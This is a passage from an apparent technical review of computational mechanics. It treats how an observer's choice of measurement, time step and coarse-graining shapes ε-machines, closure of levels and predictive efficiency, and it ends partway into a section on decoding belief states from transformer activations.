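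The coin and the exclusive-or each have a Cμ of zero, but an observer who records both needs 1 bit of memory. The two values differ exactly when the clock shows 1, so together they reveal the clock, although neither record alone contains any information about it.

Apart from the names of the symbols, an observation map is a way of sorting the four states into groups, and there are 15 ways to do this. They produce only five combinations of Cμ and hμ: the four in the table, and zero for both when the instrument always gives the same reading. All 15 records are accurate, and by the theorem, each has a unique ε-machine.

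### Harmless and harmful translations

Some changes of observable make no difference. If the observer renames the symbols one-to-one, such as by writing "tick" and "tock" instead of 0 and 1, the same pasts imply the same futures, and Cμ, hμ and E keep their values. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) give the example of an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, for which measuring pressure and volume distinguishes exactly the same conditions as measuring temperature and entropy. Adding a reading that the others already determine, such as the temperature in Fahrenheit next to the temperature in Celsius, also makes no difference.

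The renaming has to work one symbol at a time. Suppose an instrument reports each toss of a fair coin together with the toss before it. Anyone can recover the original tosses from these reports, so the instrument loses no information. But successive reports overlap, so a report that ends in heads must be followed by one that begins with heads. A forecaster has to remember the last toss, which raises Cμ from 0 to 1 bit. The entropy rate is still 1 bit per toss.

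A reversible translation of an observer's record can also change the excess entropy E, the amount of information the past gives about the future. One such translation applies to the even process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length. It copies each symbol that has an even number of 1s between it and the previous 0, and flips the rest. Each pair 11 becomes 10, and the result is the golden mean process with 0s and 1s exchanged. The inverse writes 0 wherever a 0 follows another 0, and 1 everywhere else. Cμ stays at 0.918 bits, but E drops from 0.918 to 0.252 bits.

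### From readings to causal states

Shalizi and Moore asked whether the macroscopic states of physics, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, belong to the world or to the observer. They start with the set of all *microstates*, each of which specifies the position and momentum of every particle. An instrument of limited precision gives the same reading for many microstates, so its readings partition the set. As the system moves from one microstate to the next under the laws of motion, the instrument produces a sequence of readings. Two pasts of that sequence belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future readings.

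The causal states need not match the present readings, and there are four possible relations between them:

| Causal states compared with present readings | What a forecaster needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The present reading, in full | Pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium |
| Finer | The present reading and something about earlier ones | Response of a ferromagnet to a magnetic field |
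| Coarser | Only part of the present reading | Direction of the molecules in a liquid crystal |
| Crossing | Less detail in some places and more in others | The AND of the clock and the coin |

In the gas, earlier readings don't improve a forecast made from the present ones, and different present readings give different forecasts. Each distinct set of present readings is therefore a causal state, and Cμ is the entropy of those readings. Because the microstate determines the readings, Cμ is also the amount of information they carry about the microstate.

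The response of a ferromagnet such as iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, which is called hysteresis. Someone who records only the present field cannot predict the response. They can either keep the history of applied fields or measure the iron's magnetisation as well, and Shalizi and Moore point out that the two methods are equivalent. Needing the history is a sign that a variable is missing, and a new instrument may be able to measure that variable directly.

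The missing variable is usually not unique. An experimenter who knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas can complete the description by measuring the temperature or by counting the molecules. Shalizi and Moore prove that all the most economical additions have the same entropy given the original reading, equal to Cμ minus the entropy of that reading. In the 001 process, the last symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits and Cμ is 1.585 bits. The difference of 0.667 bits is the information needed to tell whether a 0 is the first or the second in its pair. There may be no practical instrument for measuring the missing variable, and without one the forecaster has to rely on the history.

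The liquid crystal has the opposite problem. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, but a rod looks the same when turned end to end. If an experimenter recorded this direction as an arrow, the choice between the two opposite arrows would be random. Treating the two arrows as the same loses no predictive power. A variable can also be unnecessary because other variables already contain everything it could add to the forecast.

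Shalizi and Moore list the crossing relation without giving a physical example, but the AND record is a simple one. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0. After a 0, the next symbol may be certain or random, depending on the clock, so the forecaster has to split the reading 0. Some pasts that end in 0 belong to the same causal state as the pasts that end in 1, so the forecaster has to merge them. The even process has the same relation, because its state A contains every past that ends in 0 and some that end in 1.

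The observer's interests and instruments determine the readings, and the laws of motion then determine the causal states. Shalizi and Moore use this to explain how several levels of description can coexist. Every question has a definite answer, they write, but "Nature has no preferred questions". For example, someone who records the density of a fluid at each place will need local densities to predict it, while someone who records only the total or the average will find most of that detail useless. The two observers get different causal states because they are trying to predict different things.

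They go too far in claiming that the causal states of a coarse measurement cannot be finer than the states of a more detailed measurement that already predicts itself. The simple nonunifilar source is a counterexample. An observer who sees its hidden state along with each symbol has two causal states and a Cμ of 1 bit, while an observer who sees only the symbols needs infinitely many causal states and 2.71 bits. Recording less can make exact prediction harder because the observer must use the history to make up for what was not recorded.

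### How often to look

The observer also chooses the time between readings. Someone who reads the clock at every other tick always gets the same value, and cannot distinguish the clock from one that has stopped.

A gas is much more predictable over short intervals than over long ones. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of ideal gas whose pressure and internal energy someone measures once a year. Between readings, the motion of the molecules mixes the possibilities so thoroughly that one year's values don't help predict the next year's. The readings are effectively independent draws, so there is only one causal state. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they calculate that the internal energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, but only 4.4 bits of uncertainty remain for someone who knows what its value was a millisecond earlier.

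The original toy climate shows the loss in more detail. The weather n days later matches today's with probability 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

| Interval between readings | Probability of the same weather | E (bits) | Cμ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.75 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 2 days | 0.625 | 0.046 | 1 |
| 7 days | 0.504 | 0.00004 | 1 |

The wet and dry forecasts never become exactly equal, so Cμ remains at 1 bit. But with weekly readings, an observer who applied the test from the previous section at the 0.001 level would need about 3,400 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the difference. Saying that the yearly gas has a single causal state therefore means that an observer of limited precision could not detect more than one. The exact probabilities might still differ very slightly.

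Some materials behave differently at every time scale. Ordinary glass shatters under a sudden blow but is effectively a liquid under stresses that last long enough. Shalizi and Moore discuss the magnetic counterpart, spin glasses, whose response varies over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. A spin glass has many semi-stable arrangements, separated by energy barriers of different heights. Within a given period it can cross the low barriers but has almost no chance of crossing the high ones. An experimenter can predict its behaviour from the present probabilities of the arrangements it can reach, without knowing its full history. The arrangements it can reach depend on how long the experiment lasts.

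### Where to cut a continuous signal

Most instruments give continuous readings, and the observer has to cut the range into intervals before there are any symbols. The *tent map* is a convenient test case because its behaviour is chaotic but easy to calculate. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 to

f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|,

which doubles x if it is below 1/2 and doubles 1 − x otherwise. Choose the starting value at random, with all values equally likely, and apply the map repeatedly. There is no randomness after the start, but an observer who records only the interval that contains x sees a random process:

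| Cut points | Cμ (bits) | hμ (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 2.71 | 0.678 |

A single cut at 1/2 divides the range into two halves, and the map stretches each half over the whole range. Knowing which half contains x therefore doesn't help predict which half will contain the next value, and the record has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses.

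Moving the cut to 3/4 makes the ε-machine much more complicated. If x is in the lower half, the observer records "below", and the next value is equally likely to be in either half. If x is between 1/2 and 3/4, the observer also records "below", but the next value is in the upper half. If x is above 3/4, the observer records "above", and the next value is in the lower half. These are exactly the rules of the simple nonunifilar source, with the halves as hidden states and "above" as the symbol 0. An observer who misplaces the cut this way therefore needs infinitely many causal states for a system that looks like a coin toss when the cut is at 1/2.

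With the cut at 1/2, an infinite sequence of symbols identifies a single starting value, because each new symbol halves the range of possibilities. This makes the cut a *generating partition*, which *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems* (2015) defines as a partition where every symbol sequence corresponds to a unique trajectory. The symbols preserve all the information about the dynamics, so a generating partition might seem to be the natural choice of observable.

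But a system can have several generating partitions with different ε-machines. Cutting the tent map's range into quarters also gives a generating partition. The quarter that contains x shows which half x is in now and which half it will be in next, so this is the record of overlapping coin tosses again, with a Cμ of 1 bit instead of 0. All generating partitions give the same entropy rate, the highest that any finite set of cuts can give, but their Cμ can differ.

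They are also hard to find. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied what happens when experimenters choose a convenient threshold instead, as they often do. They tried 1,024 cut positions on the tent map and counted the different strings of 4 to 18 symbols in a run of about a million steps. The growth rate of this count with string length is the *topological entropy*. It is 1 bit per symbol when every string is possible, as with the cut at 1/2, and zero when the cut is at either end of the range. With the cut at 3/4, "above" can never follow "above". There are then as many possible strings as in the golden mean process, and the topological entropy is about 0.69 bits per symbol.

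Bollt and colleagues found that, as the cut moves away from 1/2, the topological entropy stays constant over long stretches and sometimes rises between them instead of falling. Strings that disappear can also come back. If a stands for a value below the cut and b for a value above it, the string abbba can occur with the cut at 3/8, cannot occur at 5/16, and can occur again at 1/4. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a small error in placing the cut does less damage than a large one.

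An exact calculation confirmed the pattern for the tent map. A similar pattern appeared in the Hénon map, a two-dimensional chaotic system, and in measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. Kimpson and O'Leary's results for fast radio bursts were also sensitive to the choice of bins.

For the Hénon map, researchers have conjectured that the generating partition follows a complicated zigzag curve, which a threshold on one variable would not produce. For many other systems, including high-dimensional ones, *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) lists it as an open problem whether a generating partition exists and how to construct one.

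### Inputs and outputs

In most of the examples so far, the observer has tried to predict everything on the record. In the input-output version of the theory, they take the *inputs* as given and predict only the *outputs*. Nix Barnett and Crutchfield define its causal states in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. Two joint pasts of inputs and outputs, h and h′, belong to the same causal state if and only if

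P(w | v, h) = P(w | v, h′)

for every string v of future inputs and every string w of outputs of the same length. In other words, the system would respond in the same way to anything the observer might feed it. The transitions need the probability of the next output y and next state j, given the present state i and the next input x. The causal states and these transition probabilities make up the *ε-transducer*. The proofs of minimality and uniqueness carry over almost line by line.

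A transducer has no single Cμ, because its inputs affect how often it visits each state. Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate this with a system that outputs 1 only when the present input and the previous one are both 0. It has two causal states, one for each value of the previous input. If every input is 1, the system stays in one state and Cμ is zero. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, it spends half its time in each state and Cμ is 1 bit. To get one number for the system, Barnett and Crutchfield take the largest Cμ over all possible input processes, which here is 1 bit.

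The division into inputs and outputs also changes the model. In the clock-and-coin device, taking the clock as the input and the coin as the output gives a transducer with one state and no memory. Exchanging the roles gives one with two states and 1 bit of memory. Neither part influences the other, and the full record is the same in both cases. For a record with many variables, Barnett and Crutchfield suggest building a transducer for each possible division and choosing the best by its simplicity or by what the researcher already knows.

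A measuring instrument is a system with inputs and outputs, so an ε-machine built from its readings describes the instrument and the measured system together. Barnett and Crutchfield ask whether there is a natural way to separate the two, and leave the question open. The overlapping coin tosses show why this is difficult, because the same record can come from a memoryless coin and an instrument that stores one toss, or from the tent map and a memoryless instrument that reports which quarter contains x. The two records are statistically the same, although the 1 bit of memory is in the instrument in the first case and in the system in the second.

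Once the observer has divided the system in two, the features of each part that matter to the other are uniquely determined. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) group pasts of one part together when they have the same effect on predictions of the other part's next step, whatever the other part's own past. Doing this in both directions gives an agent's "sensory" and "active" variables. Rosas and colleagues prove that these variables exist and are unique for any division into two parts, whether or not the division is sensible.

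The method works poorly for some divisions. If the two parts always copied the same fresh coin toss, they would always agree, but neither part's past would help predict the other, so the method would find no sensory or active variables. Rosas and colleagues measure this leftover dependence between the parts' next steps and propose using it to compare divisions.

### Environment, agent and both together

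An agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate canonical predictive models of the environment, the agent and the pair. The environment model is the ε-transducer that takes actions as inputs and predicts observations. The agent model takes observations as inputs and predicts actions. The joint model has no inputs and is the ordinary ε-machine of the exchange as it actually unfolds.

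Their example has an environment with one hidden bit and an agent with two possible actions. "Reset" replaces the hidden bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit, which is wrong with some fixed probability between 0 and 1/2. The agent follows a simple routine:

1. Reset the bit.
2. Hold it once. If the reading after this hold is 0, go back to step 1.
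3. If the reading was 1, hold once more, then go back to step 1.

The environment model has to predict the readings after any sequence of actions, including an endless series of holds. During such a series the readings accumulate as evidence about a bit that never changes. Suppose that each reading is wrong with probability 0.1. Then each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine:

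| Readings of 1 in a row after a reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the bit is 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9986 |
| Probability that the next reading is 1, if the agent holds | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.890 | 0.899 |

The zero column is for an observer who has not yet seen a reading of the new bit. The forecast in the last row keeps changing by smaller and smaller amounts, so the environment model has infinitely many causal states.

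The agent model has three causal states, one for each step of the routine, and the joint model has five. The joint model has one state before a reset, because the reset makes all earlier evidence irrelevant. It has two before the first hold, when the probability that the bit is 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the reading that followed the reset. It has two more before the second hold, when that probability is either 0.988 or 0.5, since a 1 after an earlier 0 cancels it out. With this error rate, the joint model needs about 2.06 bits of memory, and the agent model, driven by the readings it receives, needs about 1.52.

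The joint model is finite because this agent never holds more than twice in a row. It could not be obtained by simply combining the states of the other two models, one of which is infinite. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might take next. Any other action leads to a single extra state that stands for "this never happens". In the example, this model has six states, the five from the joint model and the extra one. They prove that, in general, the joint model completely determines the restricted environment model, and that the restricted model never has more states than the joint model, not counting the extra state.

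The restricted and unrestricted models describe the same hidden bit and noisy sensor, and differ only in the questions an observer may ask. Yet one needs six states and the other needs infinitely many. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model learned from an agent's experience may describe only that agent's interaction with its environment. Such a model might not predict what the environment would do if the agent behaved differently.

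## Comparing ε-machines at different levels

Two observers who record the same system at different levels of detail get two ε-machines, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine how they are related. The coarser description might be self-contained, meaning that knowing the finer details would not improve its predictions. McKenzie (2025), in the review *Emergence*, calls this property closure and treats it as the mark of a well-defined level.

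A *coarse-graining* is a map that merges detailed states into fewer, broader ones. Below, X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Except where noted, each symbol of Z depends only on the present symbol of X.

### Merging two states out of three

Consider a Markov chain with three visible states and these transition probabilities:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
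| b | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The rows all differ, so each state is its own causal state. In the long run the chain spends 2/7 of its time in a and 5/14 in each of b and c, which gives a Cμ of 1.58 bits.

Suppose an observer writes B for both b and c. The chain moves to a with probability 0.2 from either state, so knowing which state it was in would not help predict the coarse record. That record is again a Markov chain, with two causal states of probability 2/7 and 5/7 and a Cμ of 0.86 bits. The other 0.71 bits distinguished b from c, which helps predict later b's and c's but not later a's.

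*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's general test. Merging states into groups gives another Markov chain, whatever the starting point, if and only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Of the five ways to group the three states here, three pass: keeping all three apart, merging b with c, and merging everything. Merging a with b fails because a moves to c with probability 0.25 and b with probability 0.1.

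### When the merged process needs memory

If the last row is instead (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the chain returns to a with probability 0.2 from b but 0.6 from c, so knowing which of the two states it is in would help an observer who sees B predict the next symbol. At the first B after an a, b and c are equally likely. Each further B makes b more likely, because b usually repeats and c usually doesn't.

| B's since the last a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
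|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the chain is in b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the next symbol is a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.28 |

The forecast in the last row keeps falling towards 0.276 without reaching it, so every count is a separate causal state. The coarse process therefore has infinitely many causal states and a Cμ of about 2.73 bits, while the detailed chain has three states and a Cμ of 1.52 bits.

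All this memory improves the forecast very little. The table gives the uncertainty about the next coarse symbol, in bits:

| What the forecaster knows | Original chain | Changed chain |
|---|---|---|
| The present coarse symbol | 0.801 | 0.951 |
| The whole coarse past | 0.801 | 0.946 |
| The present detailed state | 0.801 | 0.883 |

In the changed chain, knowing the detailed state improves prediction by 0.068 bits over knowing only the present coarse symbol. The coarse past recovers 0.005 of these bits, and the other 0.063 require observing the detailed state. Atay and colleagues prove that the gap always splits into these two parts. So if the detailed state adds nothing to the present coarse symbol, as in the original chain, the coarse past adds nothing either.

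### Three definitions of closure

When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels of natural systems that are self-contained in the way that software is. They give three definitions:

- *Informational closure* means that the detailed past adds nothing to the coarse past for predicting the coarse future: I[past of X; next L symbols of Z | past of Z] = 0 for every L.
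- *Causal closure* compares two ways of sorting pasts. One sorts the detailed pasts by the coarse futures they imply, which gives what the paper calls the υ-machine ("upsilon-machine"). The other sorts the coarse pasts by the same futures, which gives the ordinary ε-machine of Z. The level is causally closed if the states of the two machines match one to one.
- *Computational closure* means that the causal states of Z are mergers of the causal states of X, so that anyone who knows the causal state of X can work out that of Z.

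Merging b with c satisfies all three definitions in the original chain but none in the changed chain. The υ-machine of the changed chain has three states, because a, b and c give different probabilities for the next coarse symbol. The ε-machine of Z has infinitely many states, so they cannot match those three or be mergers of them.

Here too, the definition is weaker than the word "causal" suggests, because it only compares predictions. Rosas and colleagues say that the definition supports conclusions about interventions only if X records the whole system.

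Informational and causal closure are equivalent for any coarse-graining. If the two machines match, they predict equally well, so the detailed past adds nothing. Conversely, suppose the coarse past predicts the coarse future as well as the detailed past does. The causal states of Z then predict that future as well as any summary of the detailed past can, so they determine the state of the υ-machine, by the argument behind the refinement lemma. This makes the υ-machine's state a function of the coarse past. Since that state also predicts the coarse future fully, it determines the causal state of Z. The two states determine each other, so the machines match, as in the proof of uniqueness.

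Both imply computational closure when each coarse symbol depends only on the present detailed one. Two detailed pasts in the same causal state of X give the same distribution over detailed futures, and therefore over coarse futures, so they belong to the same state of the υ-machine. Each state of the υ-machine therefore merges one or more causal states of X. Under causal closure, the states of the υ-machine are also the causal states of Z.

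The condition on the coarse symbols is necessary. Take the instrument that reports each toss of a fair coin together with the toss before it. Its record is informationally closed, because it reveals every toss up to the present. But it has two causal states and the coin has only one, so its states cannot be mergers of the coin's. (Rosas and colleagues use a record that lags one step behind the process instead. That example fails, because the latest detailed symbol is the next symbol of the delayed record, so the detailed past does help.)

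Computational closure does not imply the other two. Suppose one observer of the tent map records which quarter of the range contains x, and another records only which half. The second observer sees a sequence of fair coin tosses, which has one causal state. Merging the first observer's two causal states gives this one, so computational closure holds trivially. But the current quarter determines the next half with certainty, so the detailed past gives one bit of information about the next half that the coarse past does not. The paper's four-state counterexample has the same transitions with different labels.

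The halves behave like coin tosses only because x starts uniformly random. An observer who knew that x began in the lowest quarter would know in advance which half comes next. Rosas and colleagues regard computational closure as the less robust property because a departure from the long-run frequencies can destroy it.

Kemeny and Snell's test applies to Markov chains. Many processes are not Markov chains, but their causal states always form one, so one can apply the test to the ε-machine instead of the raw record. Rosas and colleagues prove that every informationally closed level corresponds to a merger of causal states that passes the test, if the chain of causal states is connected and does not cycle with a fixed period. Conversely, every merger that passes defines an informationally closed level, although the level's symbols may depend on the past of X as well as the present.

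### Families of closed levels

A system often has several closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who moves at random on a network of communities. Links inside communities all have the same strength, and links between communities are all equally weak. Suppose there are two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty. An observer could record which of the 80 nodes the walker is at, which of the five communities it is in, or only whether that community is small or large. All three levels are closed. A fourth level, in which the observer always records the same value, is also closed, because no detail can improve the prediction of a constant.

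The four levels are nested, but closed levels in general are only partly ordered, with the full process as the finest and the constant as the coarsest. For mergers of a finite Markov chain that pass Kemeny and Snell's test, any two closed levels have a finest closed level that is coarser than both. This level comes from merging any two states that either level merges, and continuing until no groups overlap. An order is a *lattice* if any two members have a nearest common neighbour above and another below. *An in-reachability based classification of invariant synchrony patterns* (2023) shows that a finite family with a finest member and nearest common neighbours above also has the neighbours below.

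Recording two closed levels together does not always give a third closed level. Rosas and colleagues' claim that the family of closed levels is a sublattice of all coarse-grainings is therefore too strong, since it implies that this always happens. Imagine a device with a hidden bit that keeps its value with probability 3/4 at each step. The device also displays two new bits at each step. The first is a fair coin toss, and the second equals the first if the hidden bit was 0 one step earlier and is its opposite if the hidden bit was 1. Each displayed bit is a fair toss whatever the state of the device, so each on its own is a closed level. Someone who records both can work out what the hidden bit was one step ago but not what it is now, and its present value determines whether the next two displayed bits will match. The pair is therefore not closed, and the coarsest closed level that contains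 both bits is the whole device.

Closure excluded two of the five candidate groupings of the three-state chain, but it excludes none of the 15 possible records in the clock-and-coin device. If a record has the same statistics whatever the clock shows, knowing the clock does not help predict it. Any other record already reveals the clock to an observer with an infinite past. Atay and colleagues use a stricter version of informational closure, which allows the observer only the present coarse symbol, and seven of the 15 records satisfy it.

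A closed level is not always simpler than the process it came from. If a system cycles through four states in a fixed order, and the observer writes 0 for the first two and 1 for the other two, the record repeats 0011. This level is closed but has four causal states, as many as the full process.

To remove such duplicates, Rosas and colleagues list the levels by their ε-machines and treat two levels as equivalent if their causal states match one to one. The 15 records of the clock and coin then reduce to two machines, the clock's two-state machine and the one-state machine. This ignores some real differences. For example, the clock and the AND of the two bits count as equivalent, although the clock is perfectly predictable and the AND is random half the time. The one-state machine is always on the list, so at least two levels remain for any process with more than one causal state.

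The paper proposes the whole family of ε-machines as a blueprint of the system's architecture, with different computations at different levels, rather than choosing among them. This is a reasonable response to the worry about multiple levels, since a system may have several. But the blueprint depends on which process counts as the detailed one. For example, the tent map's halves are closed relative to themselves, as every process is, but not relative to the quarters.

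Exact closure is also a demanding standard. In the three-state chain, changing the probability of moving from c to a from 0.2 to 0.201 would break it. Atay and colleagues therefore accept levels that are approximately closed and measure how far a level falls short, but someone has to choose the tolerance. By their measure, the merger in the changed chain falls short by 0.068 bits, so it would be accepted with a tolerance of 0.1 bits but not with 0.05.

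### Symmetry as a source of levels

In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proposes symmetry as an explanation for why closed levels exist. A symmetry of a Markov chain is a rearrangement of its states that leaves every transition probability unchanged. In the original three-state chain, swapping b and c is a symmetry. If a symmetry takes one state to another, it also takes every move out of the first to an equally likely move out of the second. Merging the states that a group of symmetries can exchange with one another therefore passes Kemeny and Snell's test. A smaller group of symmetries exchanges fewer states and gives a finer level, so a system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed levels.

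Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary, as Rosas notes. If the row for a became (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), swapping b and c would no longer be a symmetry, because a would move to b more often than to c. Merging b and c would still give a closed level, because both return to a with probability 0.2.

A model of diffusion by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest illustrates the hierarchy. A gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with probability q, and otherwise nothing changes. The molecules are interchangeable, so the number in the first chamber is a closed level. With 40 molecules, there are about 10¹² arrangements but only 41 possible counts.

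The saving matters most to an observer whose measurements are noisy and who must keep a probability for every possibility. Rosas calculates that one update over all the arrangements of 40 molecules would take fourteen days on a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second. An update over the 41 counts would take a few millionths of a billionth of a second, but it uses only the total of the measurements and so loses some information.

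The count is the coarsest closed level only among levels that come from rearranging the molecules, although Rosas calls it the coarsest closed level of this system. Swapping the two chambers is also a symmetry, so merging each count with its mirror image gives another closed level, the size of the imbalance, which has 21 values. Whether the count is odd or even is closed too, because every move changes it and a move has the same probability q from any arrangement. Closure does not exclude this description, though few physicists would choose it for a gas.

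Rosas also tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple models of memory in which neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in all eight orientations. Levels based on symmetry recorded, for example, the evidence for each letter regardless of its orientation. These levels predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random coarse-grainings of the same size predicted theirs. The comparison supports using symmetry to find predictable levels, but it does not rank the symmetric levels against one another.

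### Predictive efficiency

Closure does not depend on how much there is to predict, which is why constants and coin tosses pass. Shalizi and Moore propose another criterion, *predictive efficiency*, which is E divided by Cμ. It is the fraction of the remembered information that is informative about the future. They call a coarse level emergent if it is more efficient than the level it came from. Crutchfield calls the opposite case "submergence".

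Their main example is again the cubic centimetre of argon. They treat both its energy and its full molecular state as Markov processes in which every state is its own causal state, so E = Cμ − hμ.

| | Energy of the gas | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |
| Cμ (bits) | 33.3 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| hμ (bits per step) | 4.4 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| E (bits) | 28.9 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
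| Efficiency | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The energy has the higher efficiency, even though its time step is a million times longer. Shalizi and Moore point out that the unequal steps favour the molecules. With a nanosecond step the efficiency of the energy would be almost 1, and with a millisecond step the efficiency of the molecules would be almost zero. The ranking is therefore the same at either step, but the efficiencies depend on the time step and the precision of the instrument as well as on the gas. Halving the smallest energy difference the instrument can register would add about one bit to both Cμ and hμ and leave E almost unchanged, so the efficiency of the energy would fall from 0.87 to about 0.84.

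Coarser levels are not always more efficient. In the original three-state chain, E is 0.323 bits for the full process and 0.062 bits after merging b with c. The efficiency drops from 0.20 to 0.07, although the merged level is closed. The Ehrenfest gas behaves the same way. For 40 molecules and q = 0.1:

| What the observer records | Cμ (bits) | E (bits) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chamber of every molecule | 40 | 39.0 | 0.97 |
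| The number in the first chamber | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.85 |
| The size of the imbalance | 2.83 | 2.28 | 0.80 |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined |

All five levels are closed, and efficiency falls at each higher level. The molecular level is the most efficient here because each molecule moves only once in 400 steps on average, whereas the motion of real argon molecules quickly becomes unpredictable. The most efficient level is thus the energy in argon but the individual molecules in the Ehrenfest model. Choosing the most efficient closed level in the Ehrenfest model would mean tracking all 40 molecules, which the count was supposed to make unnecessary.

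Efficiency also doesn't measure how much a level predicts. Its maximum is 1, and any record that repeats with a fixed period reaches it. Suppose a system consists of the toy climate and an independent clock that alternates between 0 and 1. The whole system has an efficiency of 1.189/2 ≈ 0.59, but the clock alone has an efficiency of 1, so an observer who chose the most efficient level would watch the clock and ignore the climate. Levels can also tie. In the clock-and-coin device, 12 of the 15 records have an efficiency of exactly 1, and the other three have only one causal state, so their efficiency is undefined.

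Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, treat this dependence on the criterion as unavoidable. They use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to state what claims of emergence have in common. In their framework, a coarse-graining shows emergence if it improves some chosen property (such as efficiency), belongs to an allowed class, and does more than rename things. Looking for the best coarse-graining makes the choice of level less arbitrary only after the researcher has fixed the property and the allowed class. Even then, several coarse-grainings may tie, and the best may still be worse than the detailed description. The allowed class has to exclude harmful simplifications, because merging everything into one state passes the usual consistency tests.

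Liu and Zhang use efficiency to compare ways of predicting one process, whereas Shalizi and Moore use it to compare records of different things. For the golden mean process, the efficiency is 0.252/1.585 ≈ 0.16 for remembering the last two symbols and 0.252/0.918 ≈ 0.27 for remembering the causal state. Because all sufficient predictors of a process share the same E, the ε-machine is uniquely the most efficient of them whenever E is positive and Cμ is finite. Between levels, both the memory and the future to be predicted change, so a level can score higher because it leaves out whatever is hard to predict.

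## Looking for causal states inside transformers

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Developers train it to predict the next symbol, or *token*, in a sequence, without specifying what information it should retain. Researchers can check whether its internal numbers, or *activations*, encode the states needed for exact prediction.

At each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which initially represents the symbol at that position. In each layer, *attention* reads the lists and adds information from earlier positions, then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately and adds its result. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the network's components pass information to each other, which makes it the natural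 place to look for causal states.

Such experiments bear on three separate claims. One is that a researcher can decode predictive states from the activations. Another is that the network uses those states to make its forecasts. The strongest is that the network holds the minimal predictor and no other information about the past.

### Why next-symbol training should preserve later distinctions

During training, the network gives a probability for every possible next symbol at each position, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next symbols more probable. Training doesn't directly reward predicting beyond the next symbol. But in the 001 process, a forecaster who merges pasts that have the same next symbol, and cannot reread the earlier symbols, soon predicts badly.

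A recurrent network carries one state forward and updates it with each symbol, so it can make the best possible forecast at every step only if that state is sufficient for predicting the whole future. A transformer doesn't have to carry everything forward in one state, because attention can return to earlier positions. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that everything in the past that bears on the future should be present somewhere in a transformer's layers at each position.

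Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, cite a proof that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a sufficient summary of the past in the final layer. They prove that the final layer does hold one if its current state and the next token are also enough to predict its next state. This is the same updating condition that makes a one-symbol forecaster's memory sufficient for all futures. Ordinary training does not impose the condition, so Teoh and colleagues add it as an extra training objective. Without that objective, only experiments can show what a transformer's final layer retains.

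### Decoding belief states from activations

The founding experiment dates from 2024. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models that they had chosen themselves, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every input. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate sequences from a known hidden Markov model and train a transformer to predict the next symbol.
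2. Feed the trained network every possible input and record the residual stream.
3. Calculate the true belief state for each input with the update rule.
4. Find the linear map that brings the activations as close as possible to the beliefs.

If a is the list of activations and b the belief state, the last step looks for fixed weights W and constants c such that

b ≈ W a + c

for all inputs. The restriction to linear maps matters because a sufficiently flexible map could calculate the beliefs itself from any record of the past symbols.

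The first test used Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. In the final layer's 64-dimensional residual stream, the fit found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. Three checks suggest that this was not an artefact. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

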